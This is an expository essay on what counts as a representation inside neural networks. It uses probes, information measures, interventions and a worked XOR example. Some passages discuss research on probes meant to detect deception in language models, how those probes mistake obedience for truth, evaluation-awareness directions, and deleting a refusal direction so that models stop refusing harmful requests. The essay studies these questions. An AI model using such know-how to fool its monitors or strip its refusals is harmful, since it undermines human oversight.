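# What counts as a representation inside a learned neural network

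## The question, and a small network to test answers on

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the program does some task well, such as naming the animal in a photograph or continuing a text. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers inside the network will stand for, so researchers have to work it out after training. When they think they have, they say that the network *represents* something, such as an edge in an image, the position of the pieces on a board, or the truth of a sentence.

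The word "representation" is central to deep learning, which LeCun and colleagues described in 2015 as a family of "representation-learning methods" (quoted in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026). But what counts as a representation is contentious, according to Baker, Lange and colleagues in *Use and usability* (2026), a review by seven philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They doubt that one concept would satisfy even the seven of them. They use "internal state" as a neutral term for anything measurable inside a system, whether or not it is a representation.

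The answer matters in practice for detecting deception. Developers want to be able to tell from a language model's internals when it is misleading users, because the text it generates may not reveal it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had several open models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two kinds of argument using the models' internal states. The best probes were right more than 90% of the time.

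Suppose two researchers look at that figure. One concludes that the model represents deception, because such a simple classifier could hardly find it otherwise. The other agrees that the probe found something, but points out that the experimenters chose the name "deception". Boxo and colleagues partly agree with the second researcher, since they list as a limitation that asking a model for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

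He has other evidence to draw on. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two published deception probes on text that was false but fooled nobody, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, or an actor rehearsing a line. The probes often flagged it as deceptive. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. The task might be to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The probe then scores two ready-made replies, "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it. A probe that tracked truth would rank the true reply higher. Performance is measured by AUROC, the share of true–false pairs that the probe ranks correctly, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every pair is ranked backwards. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39,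 so most of them seem to have been tracking obedience. The exception scored 0.96 on this test but 0.00 on a companion test.

The first researcher could reply that better training data produces better probes. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included models instructed to answer falsely, so that obeying instructions did not always mean telling the truth, and it ranked every pair correctly. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that probes with narrow training data appear to rely on stylistic cues, such as hedging and shorter replies. More varied data yields probes that avoid relying on those cues, though what they detect instead remains an open question. But passing today's controls doesn't settle much. On another model, Gemma 4, one of the older probes passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for confounders almost perfectly,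 then scored 0.171 on true and false replies in conversations where the model was told to play a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

More experiments will narrow this dispute but may not end it, because the two researchers could agree on every score and still disagree about what counts as a model representing deception.

### Activations, directions, probes and interventions

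A network computes in layers, each made up of units, or neurons. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) describes a plain design in which each unit takes the outputs of all units in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit's activation is its output for a given input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

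The activations of a layer with d units form a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each unit. In a layer of two units, the direction (1, 0) gives the first unit's activation alone, and (1, −1) gives the first unit's activation minus the second's. Many researchers expect to find concepts more often in directions that combine several units than in single units. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) sets out one version of this idea, in which every concept has its own vector and the activations at any moment are the sum of the vectors for the concepts present.

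A linear probe is a direction together with an offset. It gives an input x the score

s(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where h(x) is the list of activations, w the direction and b a constant. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting sabotage and deception, have this form, apart from a fixed rescaling of h. Fitting one means choosing w and b so as to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−t·s(x))) over the training examples, where t is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. This penalty shrinks as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. A probe is therefore an instrument that researchers build, and its success establishes that the activations differ in some regular way between two piles of examples that the researchers have sorted.

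An intervention changes an internal state while the network is running, to see how the output changes. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues turned up a component that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the network's output kept returning to the bridge. An intervention can also remove part of the state. Arditi and colleagues, whose work Gupta and colleagues consider a good precedent, deleted a single direction from the activations of several open models. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests changed little.

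Probes and interventions can disagree. Gupta and colleagues note that the direction that best predicts a behaviour is often not the one that best controls it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) similarly points out that a probe might find a state that accompanies deception, which could either help cause it or be a side product. A lie detector could use either kind of state.

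### Vehicle and content

Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which researchers use both for parts of a network and for things in the world. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams found both uses within single papers. One well-known study of image networks, for example, describes features as parts of the network connected by weights, but also describes the network as "looking for" features such as a cat's eyes and whiskers.

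His remedy is to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content, as philosophers of mind have long done. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron, a direction or a pattern across a whole layer, and the content might be a dog, a curve or the truth of a sentence.

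Saying "the model represents deception" implies both that some internal structure is a vehicle and that its content is deception rather than, say, falsehood or disobedience. Both claims concern parts of the network and what those parts do for the network. Duede separates this functional sense of "representation" from a relational one, in which a whole trained network represents its subject much as a scale model represents a bridge. The two researchers are arguing about the functional sense.

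### Three questions that run together

Once we distinguish vehicle from content, the dispute divides into three questions. Which internal structures are vehicles? What determines which content a vehicle has? And are there facts about either that don't depend on how we describe the network?

*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) lists single neurons, whole layers and the entire activation space as candidate vehicles. Restricting the candidates to directions still leaves more than one. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe, erased its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance, which took about 20 rounds in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared the scores of many probes for different kinds of deception and found five clusters. Someone who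 believes that the model represents deception still has to say whether it does so with one vehicle, five, a hundred, or the whole subspace that the directions span.

The count also assumes that each direction is about deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by Harding that this method of repeated erasure cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a clear example. Researchers often fit a truth probe on conversations in which the model is expected to answer truthfully. In all of these, the true answer is also the answer that the task prescribes, so the data fit "truth" and "prescribed answer" equally well. Better data can separate those two candidates but cannot settle what the separation has to show, because that depends on whether a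 vehicle gets its content from the inputs that activate it, the outputs it leads to, its relations to other vehicles, or something else. Philosophers call an answer to this question a theory of content.

There may be no single right answer. In an example from Smith and colleagues, someone arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. Does this person believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or on a flat surface somewhere? Several such propositions would predict the same behaviour, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them is the belief. The same doubt applies to vehicles. One popular method for splitting activations into basic units yields more or fewer units depending on settings the experimenter picks, and Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one true decomposition.

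Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, an intervention can prove that a direction affects the model's output without showing whether the direction's content is deception or disobedience. A balanced dataset may distinguish between the two, but we still might not know whether the model uses the direction at all.

### The two-unit network

A large language model is a poor place to try out definitions, because every disagreement can be put down to something not yet measured. A very small network takes that excuse away. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1, and all four pairs are equally likely. It has two hidden units and one output:

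h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

The output is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the inputs, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. We assume that training on XOR produced these weights, because in some theories of content, what a structure represents depends on where it came from.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y (XOR) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
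| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

XOR is a common teaching example because it is the simplest task that needs a hidden layer. Ma (2025) explains in *Goodfellow Deep Learning* that if the four inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that require a 1 are diagonally opposite, so no single straight line can separate them from the other two. An exercise in *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* shows that the best linear fit outputs 0.5 for every input. The hidden layer maps both inputs that require a 1 to the state (1, 0), which a straight line can separate from the other two states, (0, 0) and (2, 1). *Chapter 11* of a university course on neural networks sums this up in the phrase "hidden layers learn new representations". Few would object to saying that the pair (h1, h2) represents the input in that loose sense, but it is harder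 to say what in particular the pair represents.

Each unit has an obvious description. The first, h1, equals the number of ones in the input. The second, h2, equals AND, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. In an adding circuit, an engineer would call h2 the carry digit, which has the same value as AND in every row. So the network counts the ones and subtracts two if both inputs are 1.

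Does the network also represent OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1? Neither unit has the values of OR, since h1 rises to 2 in the last row and h2 stays at 0 in the middle two, and the network as written never computes OR as a separate step. But the direction (1, −1) gives h1 − h2, which is 0, 1, 1 and 1 down the table, the same values as OR. The output can then be rewritten as (h1 − h2) − h2, which is OR minus AND. A threshold on h1 anywhere between 0 and 1 would also recover OR, so there are two candidate vehicles for the same content.

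We can see all of the network's weights and states, and there are only four possible inputs, so a probe for OR that works on all four has no other input to fail on. Two people can still accept every number in the table and disagree about whether the network represents OR.

Those who hold that a representation is any information that can be read out will ask only whether some probe recovers OR from the hidden state. Those who hold that the network must use the information will change the hidden state and see what happens to y. Others look for the network's own basic units and will accept OR only if it is one of them. Philosophers with a theory of content will ask what the hidden units are for, whether their states mirror the structure of the inputs, or what an interpreter gains by reading them as OR. Proponents of the language-relative account, which draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap,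 will not answer until someone has stated a vocabulary, a class of readouts and a test.

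## First view: a representation is information that can be read out

Machine-learning researchers often call any hidden state of a network a representation, whether or not they have tested it for anything. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes this use of the word as thinner than that of philosophers of cognitive science, since it makes "representation" mean little more than "intermediate activation".

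There is a good case for this view, though it can look careless. If a network's state varies with some property X of the input, someone who sees only the state can guess X better than someone who sees nothing. This is a statistical fact about the network and its inputs. We can establish it without a theory of what the state is for, and we can apply the same test to every layer of every network. More demanding views usually require this information too, because a network cannot use information about X that its states don't carry. Some practical tasks, such as lie detection, require nothing more.

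The usual measure of how much information a state carries is mutual information. The entropy of a property Y,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log2 p(y),

measures in bits how uncertain we are about Y before looking at anything. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Z, and mutual information is the difference:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

It is zero only when Z and Y are statistically independent.

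For the two-unit network we can work this out by hand. XOR is 1 for half of the inputs, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each hidden state determines the XOR value, so the hidden layer carries the full bit about it. The hidden layer carries less about the first input, x1. The hidden states (0, 0) and (2, 1) each determine x1, but (1, 0) arises whenever exactly one input is 1, which leaves x1 equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network is in that state half the time, so the hidden layer carries half a bit about x1.

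On this view the network represents OR, because OR has an entropy of 0.81 bits and the hidden layer carries all of it. But this standard is easy to meet. The layer has only three states, and the yes-or-no properties they completely determine are XOR, OR, AND and their negations, so it represents all six. The raw inputs determine all six too. In any network, the inputs carry at least as much information about a property as later layers do, because a theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that computing on data never increases its mutual information with anything else. For example, the last layer of an image classifier carries at most as much information about the animal in a photograph as the pixels do, so it is hard to say in these terms what the layers in between have achieved.

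### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues list four things that people may want from an internal state before they call it a representation. The state should carry information. The information should be useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals, and its format should be usable, meaning that later stages could process it. Later stages should also actually use it. Information can be useful without being in a usable format, and vice versa. Signals from the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which matters for many tasks, but in a form that needs a lot more processing. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to read from a rat's brain but no help in finding food.

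The review groups these four aspects into three levels. Level 1 requires only information, so it matches the permissive use. At this level, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This is enough for studying the mathematical properties of hidden states without first arguing about which of them count as representations. But Level 1 cannot account for error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's. Level 1 also doesn't pick out a single content. A neuron that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and surface texture, so it represents all three. Imagined scenes are also a problem, because it is unclear what present state of the world they would carry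 information about.

Level 2 requires information to be useful, in a usable format, or both. The typical test is to train a linear probe. Misrepresentation becomes possible at this level. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. At Level 1, the area represents "face or outlet", an example of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. At Level 2, if we assume that the area's task is to recognise people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. But the scientist supplies that assumption, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a dispute between scientists who choose different tasks or probes.

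Level 3 requires that the network actually use the information, which researchers usually test by intervening on the state. They can then trace a particular error to the state that caused it. However, Level 3 excludes information that has no effect yet, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and will understand only after learning the language.

Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research. That seems right, but people who read that a model "represents deception" often can't tell which level the writer meant. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the team asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and none did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers have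 actual use in mind while publishing evidence of something weaker.

### Information that a given reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical version of Level 2. It starts with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power would reveal the plans, but they are worthless to anyone with ordinary computing power. Mutual information does not reflect this difference because its definition allows every possible way of predicting one variable from the other, however much computation it takes.

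The remedy is to name the predictors that are allowed. Let V be a family of predictors, each of which takes x, or nothing at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for each value of Y. If a predictor f gave probability f[x](y) to the value that turned out to be true, it pays a penalty of −log2 f[x](y) bits. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, when they see X. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same for predictors that see nothing. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement:

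I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The set of predictors V must include some that ignore their input, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

Now let V be the linear probes, with each score s turned into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that XOR is 1. At the input, the score is w1x1 + w2x2 + b. For any weights, the scores of (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do the scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1). A good probe would need a higher total for the first pair, where XOR is 1, than for the second, where it is 0. Because the penalty curve is convex, the best linear probe scores every input 0, which gives a probability of 50% and a penalty of 1 bit each time. A predictor with no access to the input also has a penalty of 1 bit, so linear probes have 0 bits of usable information about XOR at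 the input.

One probe at the hidden layer computes the score s = k(h1 − 2h2 − ½), where k is a positive number. The score is k/2 when XOR is 1 and −k/2 when XOR is 0, so the penalty is log2(1 + e^(−k/2)) in both cases. With k = 2 the probe extracts 0.55 bits, and with k = 10 it extracts 0.99. No single probe reaches 1 bit, because none gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 1, but the definition uses the limit as k grows, which is 1 bit.

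| Property | Mutual information at input (bits) | Mutual information at hidden layer | Linear usable information at input | Linear usable information at hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

This makes sense of the claim that hidden layers learn new representations. The hidden layer adds no information about XOR and discards half of the information about x1, but it lets a linear probe read XOR. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a computed feature can only make existing information more usable. The hidden layer doesn't make OR any more usable, because a linear probe can already read it perfectly from the inputs.

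A fault can also lower V-information without changing mutual information. Suppose damage leaves h2 stuck at 0. The hidden states are then (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the network outputs 2 for the input (1, 1), where it should output 0. The hidden layer still has 1 bit of mutual information with XOR, because XOR is 1 exactly when h1 is 1, but its linear usable information about XOR has dropped to 0.

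All of these figures depend on the reader, meaning whatever extracts the information. In the undamaged network, a linear probe that sees only h1 gets 0 bits about XOR, one that sees only h2 gets 0.31, and one that sees both gets 1. A probe with two hidden units of its own could get the full bit from the raw inputs by copying the network. Whether XOR is usable at the input therefore depends on the probe, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) accordingly calls V-information "observer-relative". A linear probe is an obvious choice for the two-unit network because the output unit is itself linear, but in a large model or a brain that choice is an assumption. Baker and colleagues point out that it may be too strict, because single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, or too lenient, because a neuron is usually connected to only some of the others.

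### Has the probe found the property or learned it?

One objection to allowing any choice of reader is that a powerful probe, given enough training data, can learn almost any task from any state that preserves the input. Its success may therefore be due to what the probe learned rather than what the network learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the standard check. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word. They also built a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

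A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting that hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes on the first layer were relying on the identity of the word, which is easier to recover there. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

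Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the objection. They argued that if a probe can learn the task from the states, the states contain the information, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. They also objected to penalising probes for memorising, since memorisation is part of knowing a language. But they acknowledged that BERT, another language model, almost certainly gives every sentence its own distinct set of vectors, so its states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore teach us about language and nothing about BERT. This is a serious problem for the permissive view in its pure form, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should work out how to define ease of extraction instead. V-information, which they mention as a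 possible earlier attempt, is one way to do that.

Another way is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels with the probe's help. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) describe a setup in which Alice has both states and labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far, repeating until all the labels are sent. The total message is short if the probe learns from few examples. On ELMo's lowest layer, whose vectors ignore context, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so by selectivity the layer would seem to hold nothing about parts of speech. But the real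 tags took only 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the random ones. On this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, while the code length was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

Another weakness of selectivity is that it attributes all success on random tags to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method that reads out properties by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although a different test had indicated the opposite. One likely reason is that the model's states also help with random tags, since they make the word easy to identify. Selectivity also fails on the two-unit network. The three hidden states do not lie on one line, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of them, and the selectivity for XOR is zero even though the network computes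 XOR.

Random labels can expose a probe that memorises, but not one that reads some other property that correlates with the labels. Most of the older lie detectors seem to have read obedience in this way. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that the states encode the target property.

### What probes show in recent language models

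Current probes pass the memorisation test in many cases. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on small sequence models got at least 99.97% right on parity, which extends XOR to longer strings of bits, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by telling early from late. To control for this, the experimenters shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

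A harder test compares the probe with a classifier that doesn't use the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) probes for unsafe prompts and compares the probe with classifiers of the same kind that use counts of the words or short character sequences in the prompt. This is a larger version of the two-unit comparison between input and hidden layer. The model's states cannot contain more information about a prompt than the prompt itself does, so the comparison tests whether the model has made the property easier to read out.

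Sometimes a model has clearly done more than pass on the words in its input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probed for the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank questions by the kind of thinking they require. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, and classifiers that saw only the text did substantially worse. The results in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) are more mixed. Its probes consistently beat a shuffled-label baseline, but they did not beat a word-count classifier in every model and layer. Where they did not, the probe gives no reason to think the model did more than pass on the words.

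The most worrying recent result concerns evaluation awareness, a model's supposed sense that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for it by subtracting the average activations on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test, then checking how well the resulting direction separates new examples. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) crossed six wordings for the test prompts with six for the ordinary ones, keeping the task text identical. On four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both of their results lie within this range. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Directions built with the same wording on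 different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With different wordings, the similarity fell to 0.37.

The experiment tested only four models, of up to 7 billion parameters, and Noël says that the finding concerns the measuring method and leaves open whether models represent being evaluated. On the permissive view, the states still carry information about whichever contrast each pair of wordings draws. The experiment undermines researchers' use of a single name for all these contrasts.

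We learn even less from failed probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, the property may still be present in a nonlinear form or elsewhere in the network.

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that if a probe can predict from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. A defender of the permissive view would answer that the two claims are the same, as long as we say which probe we used.

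## Second view: a representation is information the network uses

That reply won't satisfy someone who wants to explain what a network does, because a probe may find information the network never uses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a field of moving dots and judges which way it is drifting overall. Parts of the person's nervous system carry information about single dots and small clusters. All of this information could help, but perhaps only some of the states that carry it affect the judgment. On the second view, only those states represent motion direction. Neuroscientists think a brain area called MT represents motion, partly because interfering with it changes a monkey's decisions on such tasks. A state's effect needn't show in behaviour straight away, since one part of a system may use the state by passing it to another part, such as working memory.

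### Harding's three criteria

Harding develops this view for language models. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property Z if it carries information about Z, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state for a given input could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z. Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, and she offers them as building blocks rather than a complete theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt these conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

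A state that carries no information about Z cannot help explain how a network handles Z. Requiring that the network use the information separates states that explain its success from those that merely accompany it. The third criterion, that a state can misrepresent, matters because researchers often want to explain failures. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a state can represent a word as a verb when the word is a noun.

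Harding turns each criterion into a test. A probe g maps the network's state h(x) to a probability for each label of Z. The state carries information about Z if some such probe predicts Z on new examples with average error below a chosen threshold.

Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers read the state. Harding therefore substitutes a set G of probes that could plausibly stand in for those layers. If the later layers are linear, for instance, G contains only linear probes. The first view left the choice of reader to the researcher, whereas here the network constrains it. An intervention a, which turns one state into another, ablates Z if it makes every successful probe for Z in G less certain,

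H(g(a(h(x)))) > H(g(h(x))),

while hardly changing what the corresponding probes gY predict about any other property Y:

D(gY(h(x)) ‖ gY(a(h(x)))) ≈ 0.

H is entropy, as before, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The network uses the information about Z on input x if such an intervention makes it perform worse at the task.

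For misrepresentation, the intervention has to bring the probes closer to the true labels p, again without disturbing other properties:

D(p ‖ g(a(h(x)))) < D(p ‖ g(h(x))).

The state misrepresents Z if this correction improves the output. In the example, we would change the state until the probes lean towards "noun" for "waltzes". If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

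Baker and colleagues count misuse as another kind of misrepresentation. Suppose the output weight on h2 in the two-unit network changed from −2 to −1. The hidden states would stay the same, but the network would output 1 for the input (1, 1). The fault would be in how the output unit uses the hidden state, so correcting the hidden state would be the wrong repair.

The requirement to leave other properties alone prevents false positives. Suppose BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children … at us", and loses the preference once we remove information about which nouns are singular. This suggests that BERT uses that information, unless the intervention also scrambled information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which could itself have caused the loss.

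In the two-unit network, whether OR counts as used depends on which other properties the ablation must preserve. If we must preserve only AND, we can hold h2 fixed and set h1 − h2 to its average, 3/4. The outputs then become 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 and −1/4 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0. They are worse on every input, so the network uses OR. If we must also preserve the number of ones in the input, we cannot ablate OR, because h1 is that number and h2 is AND, so an intervention that preserves both exactly changes neither unit.

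Harding expects this kind of problem. She suggests controlling for any property that appears in a plausible explanation of the behaviour, and accepts that when two properties are closely correlated, there may be no fact about which one a state represents. She also treats representation as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what we want to explain.

### Erasing a property and patching a state

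Actual experiments only approximate these ideal interventions. Researchers often erase a property by iterative null space projection, repeatedly deleting whatever a linear probe relies on, as Boxo and colleagues did for deception. If the rest of the network then performs worse on the reduced state, that is some evidence that it was using the property.

Harding points out that this procedure can remove both too little and too much. It targets only what linear probes can read, so a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property. It also makes the linear probes as uncertain as possible, though her test requires only that they become less certain. Deleting so much can damage other properties, and must do so if there are more properties than dimensions in the activation space. Researchers can partly guard against this by deleting a random subspace of the same size and comparing the damage.

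If performance doesn't drop, that isn't conclusive either, because a back-up mechanism in a later layer may have made up for the loss. Harding suggests looking at the effect one layer at a time, using the model's output layer to translate each intermediate state into word predictions.

Patching replaces a state rather than deleting part of it. Harding gives a fictional example in which the language model GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. With "he" in place of "she", it answers that the doctor was. To find where the model stores the information that determines its answer, we could save a layer's activations from the "he" sentence, write them over the same layer's activations while the model processes the "she" sentence, and let the run continue. If the answer switches to the doctor, that layer's activations carried information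 that affects the answer.

Patching doesn't require a probe, but it requires two inputs that differ in one property and agree in all others. Such pairs are easy to find for pronouns but hard to find for most other properties. Patching also assumes that the model represents the property correctly in the run that supplies the saved activations, which may be unjustified when we are investigating a model's mistakes.

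### Causal abstraction

A successful patch shows that a state affects the model's output, but not what computation the state belongs to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. Causal abstraction, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), tests whether the intermediate steps match.

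The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables, along with an alignment map that says which part of the network's state corresponds to each variable. The test then takes two inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it would have on the source. We do the same to the network, replacing the aligned part of its state with the value from the source run. This is an interchange intervention, and it succeeds if the network and the algorithm then produce the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of successes over the set P of pairs tested:

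IIA = (number of pairs in P on which the two outputs agree) / |P|.

For the two-unit network, one candidate algorithm counts the ones, computes AND, and outputs the count minus twice AND. We align the count with h1 and AND with h2. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping AND makes the algorithm output 1 − 2 = −1, and swapping h2 makes the network output −1 too. The algorithm and the network agree on all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, whichever variable we swap, so the accuracy is 100%.

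In a large network we seldom know in advance which part of the state to swap, and the right part may be a direction rather than a unit. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which part to swap. It rotates the activation space with a matrix R, so that each new coordinate can mix many units. The researcher chooses a number k, and the first k coordinates of Rh stand for the variable. The method replaces those coordinates of the base state with the source's, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs that were not used to fit R.

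This method's results depend on its restriction to rotations. The rival algorithm for the two-unit network computes OR minus AND. If we align AND with h2 and OR with h1 − h2, and swap OR while holding h2 fixed, the accuracy is again 100%. But a rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so under this method a swap along (1, −1) holds h1 + h2 fixed instead of h2. Raising OR from 0 to 1 then adds 1/2 to h1 and subtracts 1/2 from h2, which raises the output by 3/2 instead of 1.

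| Swapping OR | Accuracy over the 16 pairs |
|---|---|
| Slanted axes, h2 held fixed | 100% |
| Best possible rotation | 62.5% |
| No intervention at all | 62.5% |

The last row comes from the 10 pairs in which base and source have the same value of OR, so there is nothing to change. An accuracy figure therefore means little without this baseline. It also means little unless we know which class of alignment maps was allowed, since a proof discussed later shows that the test becomes trivial if we allow any map.

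### The Othello model

The best-known application of this view is to a small model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer language model on the move lists of 20 million random legal games of Othello. The training data contained only the names of squares, such as A4, with no board or rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That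 copy's error rate was 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not far below the 26.7% they reached on an untrained model. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, although on an untrained model they did little better than linear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

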